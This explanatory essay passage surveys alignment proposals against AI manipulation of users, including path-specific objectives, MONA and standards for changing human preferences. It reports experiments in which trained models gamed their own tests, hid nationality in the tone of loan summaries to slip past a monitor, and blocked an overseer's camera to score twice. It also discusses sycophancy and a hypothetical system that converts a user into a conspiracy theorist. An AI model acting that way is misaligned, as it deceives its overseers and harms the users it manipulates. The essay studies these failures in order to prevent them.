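Hugh's state of mind is a "delicate state", a term from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). It is hard to specify which values of a delicate state are good, and deliberately trying to control one can easily cause harm. Political beliefs are another example. Designers may disagree about how to rank them, and building even an agreed ranking into a machine might be unethical. The paper proposes giving the system no reason to influence delicate states in any direction.

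An action can affect the reward directly, or indirectly by changing the delicate state. A path-specific objective counts only the direct effect. To calculate its value, the developer picks a default action and works out what state Hugh would be in if the system had taken that action. The developer then scores the system's actual action as if Hugh were in that state.

Suppose the default is plain wording, which leaves Hugh calm. When the system proposes plan B in emotive wording, the objective uses the rating a calm Hugh would give, 0.55. Plan A scores 0.70 in either wording, so the system proposes A. If the default were emotive wording, the same method would choose B. For a single proposal, this is much the same as scoring in a fixed wording, and people who disagree about which wording is neutral would now disagree about which default to use.

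The method could be more useful over a long conversation, because it would remove the reward for making Hugh gradually more fearful, but the calculation becomes harder. The developer needs to know how Hugh would rate the tenth message if his state of mind had developed as if the system had taken the default action, but everything else had happened as it did. Nobody can observe that combination. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't generally identify these effects beyond one time step, so the developer has to trust a causal model.

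A system with no incentive to influence Hugh may still influence him. In the example, its objective doesn't favor either wording of plan A, so a language model with a habit of writing emotively might keep doing so. The proposal is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to do much harm. The paper compares a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut under random fumbling. It suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. This is only a hypothesis, and it might not hold for someone who gets most of their advice from one assistant.

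The objective also gives the assistant no reward for useful changes of mind. If the assistant tells Hugh about the neighbouring village, it gets no reward for improving his understanding. That would be a serious flaw in a tutor, though a developer could treat Hugh's knowledge as separate from his mood and protect only the mood.

### Looking only one step ahead

Sebastian Farquhar later led work at Google DeepMind on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, which doesn't require a causal model of the person (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, *MONA*, 2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later, so the system can learn long schemes that no supervisor understands. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be. Any foresight beyond one step has to come from the overseer.

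Suppose the flood assistant answers one question from Hugh and then proposes a plan. If it answers honestly, he rates the answer 0.65 and the later proposal 0.75. If it undermines his confidence in his own judgement, he rates the answer 0.60 and the proposal 0.85. Ordinary training favours undermining him, because the ratings total 1.45 rather than 1.40. MONA trains the first message by comparing only 0.65 with 0.60, so it favours honesty, provided the overseer doesn't add credit for the undermining.

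The researchers tested MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for a program that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

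The second experiment is closer to Hugh's situation because it depended on wording. A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always determined the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but for an English teacher with the same figures it stressed how little money she had left over. With MONA, nationality had no such effect on the decisions.

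In the third experiment, a simple agent moved around a grid and earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. It could earn a second point by first blocking the camera that was supposed to end the game. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. Inaccurate estimates from the overseer made the intended behaviour less reliable. Even with very noisy estimates, though, the researchers could find a planning horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

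MONA doesn't address tricks that need only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, since a flattering answer earns its high rating immediately. An emotive proposal for plan B does too. They also acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. They recommend combining MONA with methods that improve the overseer's judgement, and keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

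The overseer's estimate must also come from judging the action, not from watching what happens next. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval. Although nobody had taught the first model that tone could sway a decision-maker, it soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to take nationality into account.

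A more accurate forecast can lead to manipulation being rewarded again. The paper describes a hypothetical overseer who asks a prediction market how well each summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, thereby recommending the manipulative summary without anyone telling the overseer why.

This makes it harder to train on considered approval. Another 2025 proposal is meant to reduce sycophancy by showing raters simulated consequences of advice before they judge it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that such hindsight can bring back the longer schemes that MONA prevents. Hugh's day of reflection avoids this problem if he reflects before anyone carries out the plan. Asking users a week later how the advice worked out would not avoid it, but a developer could safely use their answers to check a system without training on them.

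Looking only one step ahead can also keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a system trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. The researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct those systems' tricks.

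### MONA with a learned overseer

In most of the grid experiments, the overseer's estimates came from a policy that already behaved as intended. Nobody has such a policy for flood planning, so a developer would have to use a learned approval model. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried this in the camera game, training one classifier to predict whether an agent's behaviour would turn out as intended and another to predict whether it would block the camera. The difference between the two predictions served as the approval.

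| Training method | Blocked the camera to score twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results files that the original researchers released, so they confirm what those files contain but don't independently replicate the training. The third row comes from Heath's own small experiments.

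With learned approval, MONA appears to have stayed safe but lost most of its usefulness. The safety result is weak, though, because an agent that can barely play the game may also be unable to cheat. Heath trained the agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. Heath notes that longer training might have produced competent agents or brought the cheating back.

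Training the classifiers also required knowing which past behaviour counted as cheating, and the developer of an approval model for Hugh would lack that knowledge. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise the trick, and a developer who could reliably label manipulative proposals would already have solved much of the problem.

### When influence changes what a person wants

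All of these methods rely on somebody's judgement, and an AI system may change that person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents this with a reward function that changes over time as the person's "cognitive state" changes. This state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, so Hugh would be in a different state after an alarming message than after a calm one.

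Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob strongly objects to seeing conspiracy theories, and the system loses 100 points for showing him one. Once converted, he enjoys them, and the system gains 100 points for each one. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. Bob would never have wanted this beforehand, though he would never want to go back afterwards.

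They compare eight standards for deciding whose judgement should count:

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores any objections they had before being influenced |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks in early views, and can still lead to harmful changes |
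| Natural shifts | The person they would have become without the AI | Doesn't let the AI help them improve on that, and can still lead to harmful changes |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of their views unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Permits quick tricks and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged | One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
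| Unambiguous improvement | Every version the person could become | May permit only inaction |

Several of the earlier proposals fit this list. Letting today's Hugh judge a plan resembles the initial standard, and Hugh's considered approval would be a privileged standard. Carroll and colleagues themselves place path-specific objectives under natural shifts. MONA, which appeared later, is close to the myopic standard but adds the overseer's foresight.

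The initial standard fails in two ways. If the system first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will try to keep him that way, even if he later starts to change his mind. The system can also push people away from the views it is serving. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, but the life makes him miserable and he comes to hate it. The AI keeps encouraging him anyway, because it still serves his original ambition.

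A system that looks only one step ahead won't pursue a slow scheme like Bob's conversion if the first step is unpopular enough. It can still produce clickbait, which people enjoy at first and then learn to distrust. A system that looks further ahead would predict the loss of trust and avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

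Their own proposal, in the last row of the table, lets the AI influence someone only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the result of the AI doing nothing. This resembles scoring a plan by its worst rating, except that it compares each version's rating of the plan with that version's rating of inaction.

Suppose Hugh would rate doing nothing 0.50 in any state of mind. He would rate Plan A 0.70 when calm, 0.75 when alarmed and 0.72 after reflecting for a day, so it passes by beating doing nothing in all three states. Plan B fails because he would rate it only 0.40 after reflecting for a day. If the developer forgot to include that reflective state, Plan B would pass too.

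Now suppose Hugh would rate doing nothing at 0.71. Both plans fail, because a calm Hugh rates A at 0.70 and B at 0.55. The AI has to leave the town as it is, even though Hugh would prefer plan A after thinking about it for a day. Carroll and colleagues find the same problem in their examples, including Bob's, where doing nothing is the only policy that every version of Bob accepts.

They base their conclusion on small invented cases, which can't show that no better standard exists. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without first agreeing on a theory of how to do it.
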